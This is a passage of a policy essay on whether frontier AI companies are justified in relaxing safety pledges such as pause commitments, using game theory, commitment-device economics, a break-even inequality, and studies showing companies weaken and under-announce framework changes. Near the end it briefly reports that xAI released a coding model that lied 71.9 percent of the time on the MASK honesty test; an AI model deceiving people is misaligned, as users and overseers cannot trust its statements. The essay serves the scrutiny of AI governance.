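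These calculations assume both sides agree on the danger. A rival that puts the chance of losing control at 1 percent isn't in a stag hunt, whatever the careful company believes. If that rival also thinks losing the race is only half as bad as winning is good, then with the same nine-to-one ratio it prefers a joint race to a joint pause whenever it puts the chance of losing control below about 2.7 percent.

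In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that today's environment does not fit the prisoner's dilemma and that he does not think of the race as a coordination problem. His reason is that some close rivals would welcome a pause. That alone does not rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival gains from a one-sided pause in that game too. He must also claim that these rivals would turn down a joint pause if someone offered it.

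If Karnofsky is right, a promise to pause cannot persuade opportunists to hold back, and if the promise depends on everyone else pausing, its condition will never be met. Relaxing the promise would not end any cooperation with opportunists, because there was none. But they would presumably oppose a law that bound everyone, so a company that shares Karnofsky's view should expect to have to overcome their opposition to get one passed. A single opportunist is enough to spoil a joint pause among several willing companies, provided the opportunist is close enough to catch up while they wait.

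If Karnofsky is wrong and the leading companies are in a stag hunt, relaxing a promise does damage. Each company pauses only if it expects the others to, so if one publicly says it will no longer pause alone, the rest have a reason to prepare for a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, keeping the promise alone would put a company at a disadvantage, but a joint agreement with penalties could make everyone better off. Karnofsky says he would not want Anthropic to continue with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose that everyone stop racing, which is a reason to stay in front even for someone who hopes for a stag hunt.

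### Whether rivals would respond to a pause

Each side moves once in those tables, but companies can watch one another and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that continually choose how fast to advance. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

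When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, always racing is no longer a stable strategy, and the firms can keep to the speed of safety research without government intervention. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows down, sees its rival keep racing, and then resumes racing. It earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had never slowed. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a firm can test a rival's intentions without losing much.

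In this model, information about a rival's progress helps firms sustain restraint. If firms can hide new AI models until release, one can secretly build a lead before its rival reacts, and the longer the delay, the harder restraint becomes. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite effect because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to one another. A commitment to reveal internal progress may therefore do more for a joint slowdown than a commitment to stop.

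*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, assumes that stopping is permanent. It opens with a conversation at Davos in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that he would prefer that but doubted anyone could enforce it. In the model, once the danger is high enough, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, one can stop knowing that a rational rival will follow.

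That result no longer holds if a firm suspects that its rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, the firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and faster detection can at first make matters worse by tempting each firm to wait until the other has stopped. Karnofsky's opportunists are rivals of this type, so his disagreement with people who favour a unilateral pause is largely about how many such companies there are and how close they have come.

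There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players responded to their opponent's previous choice, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A careful company that falls behind may therefore be tempted to abandon more than one promise. But the same result suggests that a company could make a rival less careful by overtaking it. Company boards may behave differently from players in a game, so the finding is better evidence that the temptation exists than of how strong it is.

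### Promises that must hold when breaking them looks best

A company that makes a pause commitment is trying to control its own later choices. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who sees the fire has reason to believe the army will fight. Burning the bridge would not convince the enemy if the army could rebuild it overnight.

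Economists took longer to accept the point. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that discretion can produce worse results than a rule. As Stanley Fischer explained in 1988, discretion had seemed at least as good as any rule, since a policymaker who was free to choose could always do what the rule would have required. Suppose a government announces that it will not protect houses on a flood plain. People expect that once they have built there, the government's best choice will be to put up a dam, so they build. Each decision is sensible when the government makes it, but the result is worse than if it had been unable to change its mind. Economists call this time inconsistency. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* applies the idea to monetary policy, where a central bank's freedom to choose leads to higher inflation.

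The same thing can happen to a safety promise. Suppose a company gains 2 units of benefit in advance by promising to pause, because engineers hurry to finish the safeguards and officials take the danger seriously. There is a 30 percent chance that the promise will require it to pause, and it would then lose 5 units by doing so. The promise is worth making, since the expected loss is only 1.5 units. But when the time comes to pause, the company already has its 2 units and can avoid losing 5 by backing out. If everyone expects it to back out, engineers and officials won't respond to the promise, and the company won't get the 2 units.

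So a promise becoming painful to keep is a weak reason to relax it. The company made the promise for that situation, and both METR and Anthropic had foreseen the temptation in 2023. A better reason would be something the company did not know at the time and could not have allowed for.

Karnofsky answers that a rigid promise makes it harder for a company to do wrong later if it predicted the future well, but can bind it to the wrong act if it predicted badly. He has very low confidence that he could define in advance the circumstances that call for a unilateral pause. His argument is a strong objection to detailed technical promises about systems that nobody has built.

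Ignorance can also be a reason for rules, though. Milton Friedman, whose case for a fixed rate of money growth the St. Louis Fed also describes, argued that policymakers with imperfect information could do harm even with the best intentions, and that a simple rule would at least prevent that harm. Whether ignorance favors rules or discretion depends on which mistake is worse. If a needless pause would lose the company a year's lead and a needless advance could cause a catastrophe, the company should accept some needless pauses. But a pause that hands the lead to a reckless rival may also cause a catastrophe.

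A company can also make a promise less rigid without abandoning it, by promising different actions in different circumstances, as METR's escape clause did, or by giving somebody else the power to release it. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told his crew to ignore him if he begged them to untie him. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company to a mast. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but points out that the company could always revise the policy, which meant that, unlike Ulysses, it could release itself.

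Stronger commitment devices may help more. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of doom, and in large enough markets firms race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value. Commitment devices improve the outcome in some of the paper's settings but not all.

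### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The first premise of the frontier argument is that others will build the technology anyway. Moral philosophers have closely examined a similar excuse. Glover (1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing weapons because somebody else would take it otherwise. Glover observes that most people don't take this excuse very seriously, but it is hard to refute for anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences.

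Glover judges acts by their consequences, and he accepts that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong on that account. He objects to careless claims that an act makes no difference. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, explains several of the mistakes he identifies. One is a size illusion, since a gift to famine relief may save a life even though it does not end the famine. Another is to count a small share of a large harm as zero. If a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates, no villager would notice the loss of one bean, but each bandit has taken the equivalent of a whole lunch.

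A frontier company's contribution to the speed of AI progress is like the beans each bandit steals. If five companies each bring dangerous systems forward by a few weeks, none of them can excuse itself by saying that the other four would have carried on. Under Glover's principle, each would bear a share of the harm. The excuse is stronger when a rival would fully replace the company's contribution, for example by releasing an equally capable model on the same day.

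Glover also describes spirals, in which an act that seems to change nothing alters what others do next. A vote for a losing party may stop it from losing still more support. A broken promise can start a spiral if each company cites the last one's to justify its own. Refusals can have the opposite effect, and Glover thinks they help create a climate in which it is easier to resist social pressure.

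Other replies don't depend on such side effects. Tony Blair defended British arms sales in 2002 by saying that someone else would supply the arms. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* responds that even moral theories concerned only with consequences cannot justify this kind of argument. But as Glover recognised, they can if someone else would certainly do exactly the same thing. Pomona College objects that Glover looked only for a burden on other people. It argues that not doing one's part in a shared effort is unfair even when nobody suffers for it. This objection applies only if there is a shared effort, which Karnofsky doubts.

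The frontier argument goes further than the weapons scientist's excuse, because its defenders say that their company's participation makes the outcome better, not merely no worse. The legal philosopher John Gardner shows how such a claim could in principle justify almost anything. In his example, kidnappers will torture a hundred people to death unless he tortures one, and he stipulates that they are not bluffing. A company that relaxes a safety promise knows what it is giving up, but it has no such guarantee about what its rivals would otherwise do, only a forecast.

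### A break-even condition

That forecast can be put into a simple inequality. Let q_r be the company's chance of staying at the frontier if it relaxes the promise, and q_k its chance if it keeps it. Let d be the amount by which the company's presence at the frontier, rather than behind it, lowers the chance of catastrophe, after subtracting any danger it adds by speeding up the field. Relaxing the promise then gains (q_r − q_k) × d. It also adds a, the extra risk from the company's own less protected models, and i, the harm from rivals who imitate the change and people who lose trust. The company should relax only if

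(q_r − q_k) × d > a + i

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 90 percent chance of staying at the frontier if it relaxes its promise and a 60 percent chance (q_k) if it keeps it. Its presence there cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Relaxing adds 0.3 points of risk through the company's own models and 0.4 through imitation and lost trust. The gain from relaxing is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points and the harm is 0.7, so the company should keep its promise. If q_k were only 40 percent, the gain would be 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 points, and relaxing would be better. The gain and harm are equal when q_k is 55 percent.

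The company multiplies the value of its presence by how much the promise changes its chance of staying, not by its whole chance of staying. A company that says "we do a great deal of good at the frontier, and this promise threatens our place there" has estimated d but left out the rest of the calculation. Small errors in d also matter. If the company thinks its presence is worth 2 points when it is really worth 1, the second trade also fails, by 0.5 to 0.7. Tan's saviour premium suggests that companies are likely to overestimate d, since their estimate depends directly on how careful they think they are.

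The three games affect different terms. In a stag hunt, i may be large because rivals respond to relaxation by abandoning their own restraint. Among opportunists, i is small because they had no restraint to abandon, and q_k may be low if they are close behind. A company that believes it faces opportunists will find relaxation much easier to justify, so it should have evidence about those particular rivals.

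Theory cannot supply any of the five numbers. It also cannot establish that d is positive, because a company may speed up its rivals more than it improves their safety. In that case, the left side of the inequality is zero or less whenever relaxing helps the company stay at the frontier, and no threat to its position can justify breaking the promise.

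## What evidence would show that the trade bought safety influence

A company that relaxes a commitment to stay at the frontier is making a trade. It gives up a protection and expects safety influence in return, meaning safer conduct by other companies, governments or the field that would not have happened without its place there. Four tests can show whether it got what it paid for:

- Need: keeping the commitment would have cost the company its place (the third premise of the frontier argument).
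- Attribution: that place caused others to behave more safely (the second premise).
- Use: the company used its influence for safety when this was costly (the fourth premise).
- Balance: the gains exceeded the harms (the fifth premise).

The first premise, that others will build frontier AI anyway, affects the tests of both need and balance. A company that pauses loses its place only if rivals keep going, and the harm from speeding up the field is smaller if those rivals would have moved just as fast without the company. If nobody has the evidence to apply a test, its result is unknown rather than a failure.

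### Need

A company passes this test if records from before the decision show that the commitment was about to delay it, and by roughly how long. These records would include test results for a model at or near the threshold and a schedule for the missing safeguards. Suppose the safeguards would be ready five months after the model, and the company would drop out of the leading group after a three-month delay. It then needed to relax the commitment or find another way to save time. If the safeguards would be ready only one month after the model, the company fails the test, even if competition is fierce. It also fails if it could have kept its place without relaxing the commitment, for instance by moving staff to work on the safeguards.

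Rapid releases by rivals show that there is a race, but not that a company needs to relax its safety commitments to keep up. A company's warning that it will one day be unable to keep a commitment and stay at the frontier is also weak evidence until the company says when that will happen and how long the commitment would delay it.

Outsiders can check the estimate later if the company builds the safeguards anyway. The completion date gives a rough upper limit on the delay, because engineers would probably have worked faster if a release had depended on the safeguards.

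Many commitments are too vague for this test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that vague wording made it hard to predict what a company would do or to determine whether it had kept its word. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and a company can hardly show that such a promise was about to constrain it.

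### Attribution

Political scientists have a similar problem when they try to measure lobbyists' influence. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) compares three methods: tracing the steps from lobbying to a decision, asking people which groups had influence, and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted. Tracing tends to underestimate influence, because a gap in the documents can look like a lack of influence. Comparing outcomes with what groups wanted tends to overestimate it, because groups sometimes get what they want for other reasons.

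For a frontier company to pass the attribution test, a rival or government must have changed course after the company acted, without having already planned to. The people who made the decision must name the company's example as a reason, and no law, summit or outside group can explain the change equally well. The company's place at the frontier must also have mattered. If a rival would have adopted the same technique from a university, the company influenced the rival but did not need to be at the frontier.

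Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, shows how much different findings should count. In her example, an evaluator wants to know whether one organisation's report influenced another's strategy. She estimates how likely each finding would be with and without influence. For an evaluator who starts at 50 percent, her estimates imply these levels of confidence:

| Finding | Chance of finding it if there was influence | Chance if there was none | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
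|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly similar content | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Large amounts of identical text | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| Confidential drafts shared beforehand | 70% | 15% | 82% | 26% |

A lack of similar content is much stronger evidence against influence than similar content is for it. Two AI companies may have similar safety frameworks because both worked from the same outside proposal. Befani recommends replacing a broad claim, such as "X influenced Y's policy", with a narrow one about which document Y used, how Y used it, and in which part of its policy.

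Meetings with officials are poor evidence of influence. Dür warns against judging influence by the amount of lobbying, since groups also lobby to attract or satisfy members. But a lack of visible change doesn't prove that a company failed, because the company may have prevented something worse. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of lobbying success depend on whether researchers consider the reversion point, the rule that would apply without the new policy. A company that takes credit for a weak law should therefore show that the alternative was a weaker one or none at all.

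### Use

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the journalist Hashim (2026) judges a company's access to policymakers in Washington by whether the company uses it to push for tough regulation, even against its own interests.

A company passes the use test only if it has used its access, reputation or bargaining power to get others to act more safely, and has given up revenue, time or political favour to do so. It fails if it had a clear opportunity to influence others and stayed silent, or if it used its access to weaken a rule that would have bound it. Strict filters that drive away customers sacrifice revenue, but they count as using influence only if the company also tries to get others to adopt them.

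A company's support for regulation is weaker evidence than it seems. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita explains that firms may back common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace with rivals. A company can therefore support such a law out of self-interest. Its support is stronger evidence when the rule burdens it more than its competitors.

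Lists of good and bad deeds don't settle the matter either. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Calvin and Amodei each chose examples that supported their case. A fairer count would list every occasion in a given period when safety and revenue conflicted, such as every bill that would have bound the company, and record what the company did each time.

Even when a company makes a sacrifice, observers may learn little about its next decision. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States could reassure its adversaries, distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared action difficult or impossible. A company that supports a bill it dislikes this year can oppose the next one, but it has much less freedom to change its mind if it gives an outside body a veto over its releases.

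### Balance

An observer then weighs the gains that passed the attribution test against the harms already described (riskier models, imitation, lost trust and a faster field) over the same period. A company that takes credit for safeguards its rivals copy must also accept blame if they copy its relaxed commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that several companies already measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

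Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but ranges may be enough to judge the trade. Suppose the gains cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. If the harms add 0.1 to 0.2 points, the trade lowers the overall risk even on the most pessimistic figures. If they add 1 to 2 points, it raises the risk even on the most optimistic ones. If they add 0.4 to 0.7 points, the ranges overlap and we can't tell whether the trade lowers or raises the risk.

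The absence of a disaster is very weak evidence that the trade was good. If relaxing a commitment adds a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in a year, the year will still pass without that catastrophe 99 times in 100. A new safety measure announced at the same time counts as a gain from the trade only if the company could not have introduced it while keeping the old commitment.

### Why a stated motive proves little

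A company that relaxes a commitment will nearly always say that it did so for safety. A company that cared only about revenue would have almost as much reason to say this as a sincere one, since customers, recruits and officials all prefer to hear it. Statements of motive have very high "fakeability", the term *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it implies.

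A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change someone's mind. It is the chance of seeing the observation if one explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the other is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a trade is sincere and effective or merely commercial. With invented numbers:

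| Observation | Chance if sincere and effective | Chance if commercial | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the trade is sincere and effective, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company states a safety motive | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| The company uses its influence at a cost | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 75% |

Repeating the statement adds little evidence. Ten independent statements would raise the probability that the trade bought safety influence to 63 percent, but a company that has published one such statement would publish the other nine whether or not the trade bought influence. Seeing no use of influence that required a sacrifice would lower the probability from 50 to 33 percent, because the chance of seeing none is 0.4 if the trade bought influence and 0.8 if it didn't.

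The ratio of 3 holds only if supporting the law went against the company's interests. If a commercial company would have supported the same law half the time because the law suited it, the ratio falls to 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and the observer's confidence should rise only to 55 percent.

A third explanation is that the company is sincere but ineffective. It would make the same sacrifices as an effective company without changing what anyone else does. If all three explanations start out equally likely, a sacrifice raises the probability of each sincere explanation from 33 percent to only 43 percent. Evidence of sacrifice can make a purely commercial motive less likely, but only evidence that the company caused others to change what they do can separate the two sincere explanations.

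### Studies that could do better

One study design compares the company with safety-minded bodies that aren't at the frontier, such as evaluators, research institutes and academics. If they influence the same officials or rivals as much as the company does, being at the frontier adds little influence. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) applies a similar approach to ordinary politics, using a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities to examine how far groups that hardly lobby still feel they get what they want.

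Suppose a frontier company and a group of evaluators each make 20 requests of similar difficulty, and officials grant nine of the company's and seven of the evaluators'. Being at the frontier would then explain only about two of the company's nine successes, and even those might be due to chance. The comparison would understate the company's influence if the evaluators succeeded partly because the company gave them access to its models, and overstate it if the company asked only for what officials were already inclined to grant.

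Another design is to trace individual decisions through drafts, emails, minutes and interviews. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group advises evaluators to specify what evidence each step should have left before they look for it. For a rival's new safeguard, this might include a memo that discusses the company's version and a decision soon afterwards. Dür describes a method that combines the company's account of its influence, the accounts of other key players and the researcher's own reconstruction. Interviews alone are unreliable because lobbyists may exaggerate their influence and decision-makers like to appear independent. A rival's admission that it copied the company therefore deserves more weight than the company's own claim of influence, though Befani warns evaluators to consider what a friendly witness might gain by giving credit.

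Evaluators disagree about how much tracing can establish. *Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016) argues that comparisons with what would otherwise have happened cannot capture the complexity of policy change, and that evaluators should instead establish whether a clearly defined process took place. This approach can show whether a company's example reached a rival's board. But the frontier argument is about what would have happened if the company had fallen behind, so testing it requires some comparison with that scenario.

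Researchers can also compare rivals before and after a company changes its practices. *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Cao, Liang and Zhan, 2019) did this using shareholder proposals on social responsibility that narrowly passed or failed. Such close results are almost like random assignment, so the companies on either side of the line should otherwise be similar (Flammer, 2013, *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*). After a proposal narrowly passed and the company carried it out, its competitors adopted similar practices. This shows that something like a race to the top can happen in ordinary business, although most such practices probably cost far less than a long pause in AI development.

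There is no comparable lottery among AI developers, and there are too few developers to support firm statistical conclusions. Researchers could still compare a company's closest competitors with developers that don't compete with it for staff or customers. If only the close competitors adopt a safeguard soon after the company does, its example is a more likely cause than a summit that both groups attended. The same comparison after the company relaxes a safeguard would help measure the harm from imitation. To test whether being at the frontier adds influence, researchers could follow one company over time and see whether rivals copy it more when its models are ahead.

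### What a company could publish in advance

All of these studies would be easier if a company said what it expected before it made the trade. Otherwise it can look back over several years, pick out whatever improved and call that its influence. An advance statement would contain:

- the influence it expects, as a specific change by particular rivals or governments, with its estimate of how likely the change would be anyway
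- the date by which it expects the change
- the cost it will bear to bring the change about
- the point at which it would conclude that the trade had failed, and what it would do then

For example, a company might predict that by the end of 2028, at least two of its four closest rivals will let outside evaluators test new models before using them internally. It might put the chance at 60 percent if its influence works and 20 percent if it doesn't. It could promise to support a law requiring such tests, even if the law delayed each of its releases by two months, and to restore the old commitment if the prediction proved wrong. With these numbers, a correct prediction would triple the odds that the company's influence works, and a wrong one would halve them.

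The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* makes a similar request of people who think a safety-minded company should shut down in some circumstances but not yet. It asks them what those circumstances are, how anyone will know when they arrive, and how anyone can know that the company will follow through.

Shareholders who stay invested in a company to improve it make an argument much like the frontier argument, and some have set a deadline. In 2018 the Church of England's General Synod, its governing assembly, backed a five-year strategy of engaging with high-carbon companies and selling its holdings in fossil fuel companies not in line with the Paris climate agreement. The Church's investing bodies set hurdles based on data from the Transition Pathway Initiative and made them stricter over time. In June 2023, the Church of England (2023) reported that some companies had made significant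 progress but no fossil fuel company had passed that year's hurdles. The Church Commissioners and the Pensions Board announced they would disinvest. *‘We tried, but we failed’* (Church Times, 2023) reported that Synod members welcomed the decision but regretted that the Church had not changed the industry more.

The Church could sell its shares and carry on with its work, but an AI company that left the frontier would give up much of its business, so the company would be more tempted to choose easy targets or move the deadline. Publishing a target could also alert opponents, and Dür notes that lobbyists sometimes play down their influence to avoid provoking a counter-lobby. A company could address both problems by giving the sensitive parts of its statement to an outside body, which would publish them after the deadline and decide whether the company had met its targets.

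## Studies comparing successive safety policies

Researchers cannot test whether relaxing a commitment gained a company influence over safety until they know that the company relaxed it. This can be hard to establish because a safety framework contains dozens of commitments, and the company that rewrites it also writes the summary of what changed. Several research teams have systematically reviewed many companies' commitments, but only one has tracked how they changed from version to version across the industry.

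### Tracing each commitment

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, together with whatever each developer had published to explain its revisions. Seven of the developers had revised their frameworks, and Zhu traced twelve of their nineteen revisions in four steps:

1. List every commitment in the older version, meaning any statement that the company will, intends to or may do something.
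2. Find the matching passage in the newer version and class the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened. List new commitments separately.
3. Keep only material changes, which alter what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firm it is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result.
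4. Compare each material change with the company's own account. The change is announced if someone reading only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or its general kind, but not the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent.

Meta announced that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft reported "adjusting" how often it would review its framework but did not say that it had doubled the interval to twelve months. OpenAI had committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. It replaced that commitment with a discretionary clause, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

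Zhu's counts, added up by company, are:

| Company (revisions traced) | Commitments in older versions | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2) | 142 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
| OpenAI (1) | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind (2) | 72 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% |
| Meta (1) | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft (1) | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
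| Naver (1) | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI (4) | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or moved it 75 percent of the time. Leaving out the changes that went in both directions lowers the figure to 70 percent. Of all the commitments in the older versions, companies weakened about 43 percent, strengthened 14 percent and left the rest materially unchanged.

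The companies also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. The claim that companies mostly weaken their existing commitments is therefore well supported, but whether their policies have become weaker overall depends on how much the new commitments are worth.

Anthropic weakened more commitments than any other company, partly because it had made so many. Anthropic and OpenAI each weakened about 73 percent of their older commitments. Even this comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because Zhu's totals include only its two largest revisions, while xAI's total includes a revision with only one material change. Google DeepMind weakened 17 commitments and strengthened 7 in September 2025, then weakened 6 and strengthened 10 in April 2026.

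### What companies disclose about their changes

In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, companies fully announced 36 percent of the material changes, partly announced 34 percent and did not mention 30 percent. They fully announced 30 percent of weakenings, compared with 48 percent of strengthenings. They left out weakenings and strengthenings at similar rates (33 and 30 percent), so the difference is mainly that they described weakenings more vaguely.

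This could happen without any intent to mislead. People who write changelogs may think in broad themes and miss individual changes, but then they should miss strengthenings as often as weakenings. Zhu thinks the pattern better fits organisations that advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen, but does not infer a motive, since the writers may just be enthusiastic about the new measures.

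Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy ran to more than 14,000 words and openly defended dropping the pause commitment, but it did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes. For five other revisions, Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every alteration. Zhu checked one redline and found that it marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's prose summaries had not fully announced. Zhu recommends that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction. California already requires companies to publish a justification for material changes, but they can meet this requirement with a general explanation.

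These results are more reliable on whether commitments weakened than on whether companies disclosed the changes. Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed the entries that were doubtful or were disputed in later rounds. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.92 for how a commitment had changed but only about 0.6 for whether the company had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. During rechecking, the share of unannounced changes fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the share of weakenings hardly changed. No person other than Zhu coded the texts independently, and Claude, which did much of the work, is made by one of the companies under study.

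### Scoring the policies against other industries

Stelling and colleagues assessed the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from standards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, giving less credit for "may" than for "will". Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI (33), G42 (24), Meta (21) and Google DeepMind (20). xAI scored 16 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18 percent.

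A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, which suggests that most companies could promise much more than they do. However, companies outside the leading five had the highest score on 16 of the criteria, and a company with weaker models can make strict promises more easily because it is less likely to have to act on them.

One researcher first scored three of the four areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, but no measure of how often the scorers agreed. The scores reflect whether a policy described a process, not how good the process was. The team's organisation, SaferAI, had also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, so it does not reflect the loss of the pause commitment.

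Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their safety frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues found that both had made some commitments vaguer or weaker without clear justification. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed a numerical benchmark from one of its danger thresholds and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models.

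Zhu's counts for the same revisions support this finding but also include improvements. xAI, for instance, strengthened 10 commitments and weakened 17, but published no explanation. Google DeepMind published a post about its revision but did not fully announce any of its 17 weakenings. Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as evidence that a company can publicly explain a major relaxation.

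### Checking promises against published conduct

A company can also break a promise without changing it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept the eight commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024.

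OpenAI met 83 percent of the indicators, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple, which had signed last, met 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if both had answered at random. The whole team settled the remaining scores by discussion.

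A "yes" in this study means the researchers found published evidence. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero, which may help explain why eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. The study gives two averages for that commitment, 17 percent where Palantir is scored at zero and 23 percent where it is given full marks. Companies also received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio if their models produced neither.

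The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The gap may mean that frontier companies are more careful, or that closely watched companies publish more about themselves. The scores are also from a single date, so they cannot show whether any company's conduct improved after it made the commitments.

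### Grading by expert judgment

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. A panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers chose their own weights. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how much they agreed. Companies also earned credit for answering the institute's survey.

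The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, but its reviewers still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its safety framework, a B−. The company that weakened the most commitments in Zhu's count could still have the strongest remaining policy, because it started with the most detailed one. Companies that promised more at the start therefore tend to rank higher on their current policies but also to have more weakenings counted against them.

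### How often companies give competition as the reason

None of these studies counted the reasons companies gave for each change, but Zhu's figures show that companies' accounts of their revisions gave no reason for at least about 45 percent of weakenings, because they didn't mention them. These include all 43 of xAI's weakenings and about a third of the weakenings in revisions that companies did explain. Zhu did not count explanations by individual employees, such as Karnofsky's essay on version 3.0, so staff may have explained a few more.

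Competition was clearly a reason for some important relaxations, including Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones, a change noted in its changelog. The Future of Life Institute found that some of the four companies that had retreated from pause pledges cited conditions that depended on competitors.

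A clause about rivals governs future decisions and may never be used, so it differs slightly from a relaxation caused by rivals. Companies also give reasons other than competition. Microsoft attributed its new review schedule to regulatory obligations. Nobody has yet shown what share of relaxations companies attribute to competition. Other researchers could classify the stated reasons using the coded passages Zhu has released, though the stated reasons might not be the real ones.

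### Why weaker text need not mean weaker practice

A company may continue a safety practice after it stops promising to. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company may promise less even as it becomes more careful. In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all loosened parts of their frameworks. That same year, several companies released models with additional safeguards. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), they did so because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

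A company can also relax its practice before it changes its written policy. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws on the Midas Project, which monitors companies' compliance with their safety policies. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, arguing that the threshold did not apply to coding models. Zhu records that xAI replaced the numerical threshold with a qualitative standard in June 2026, so comparing only the policy texts would date the relaxation ten months too late.

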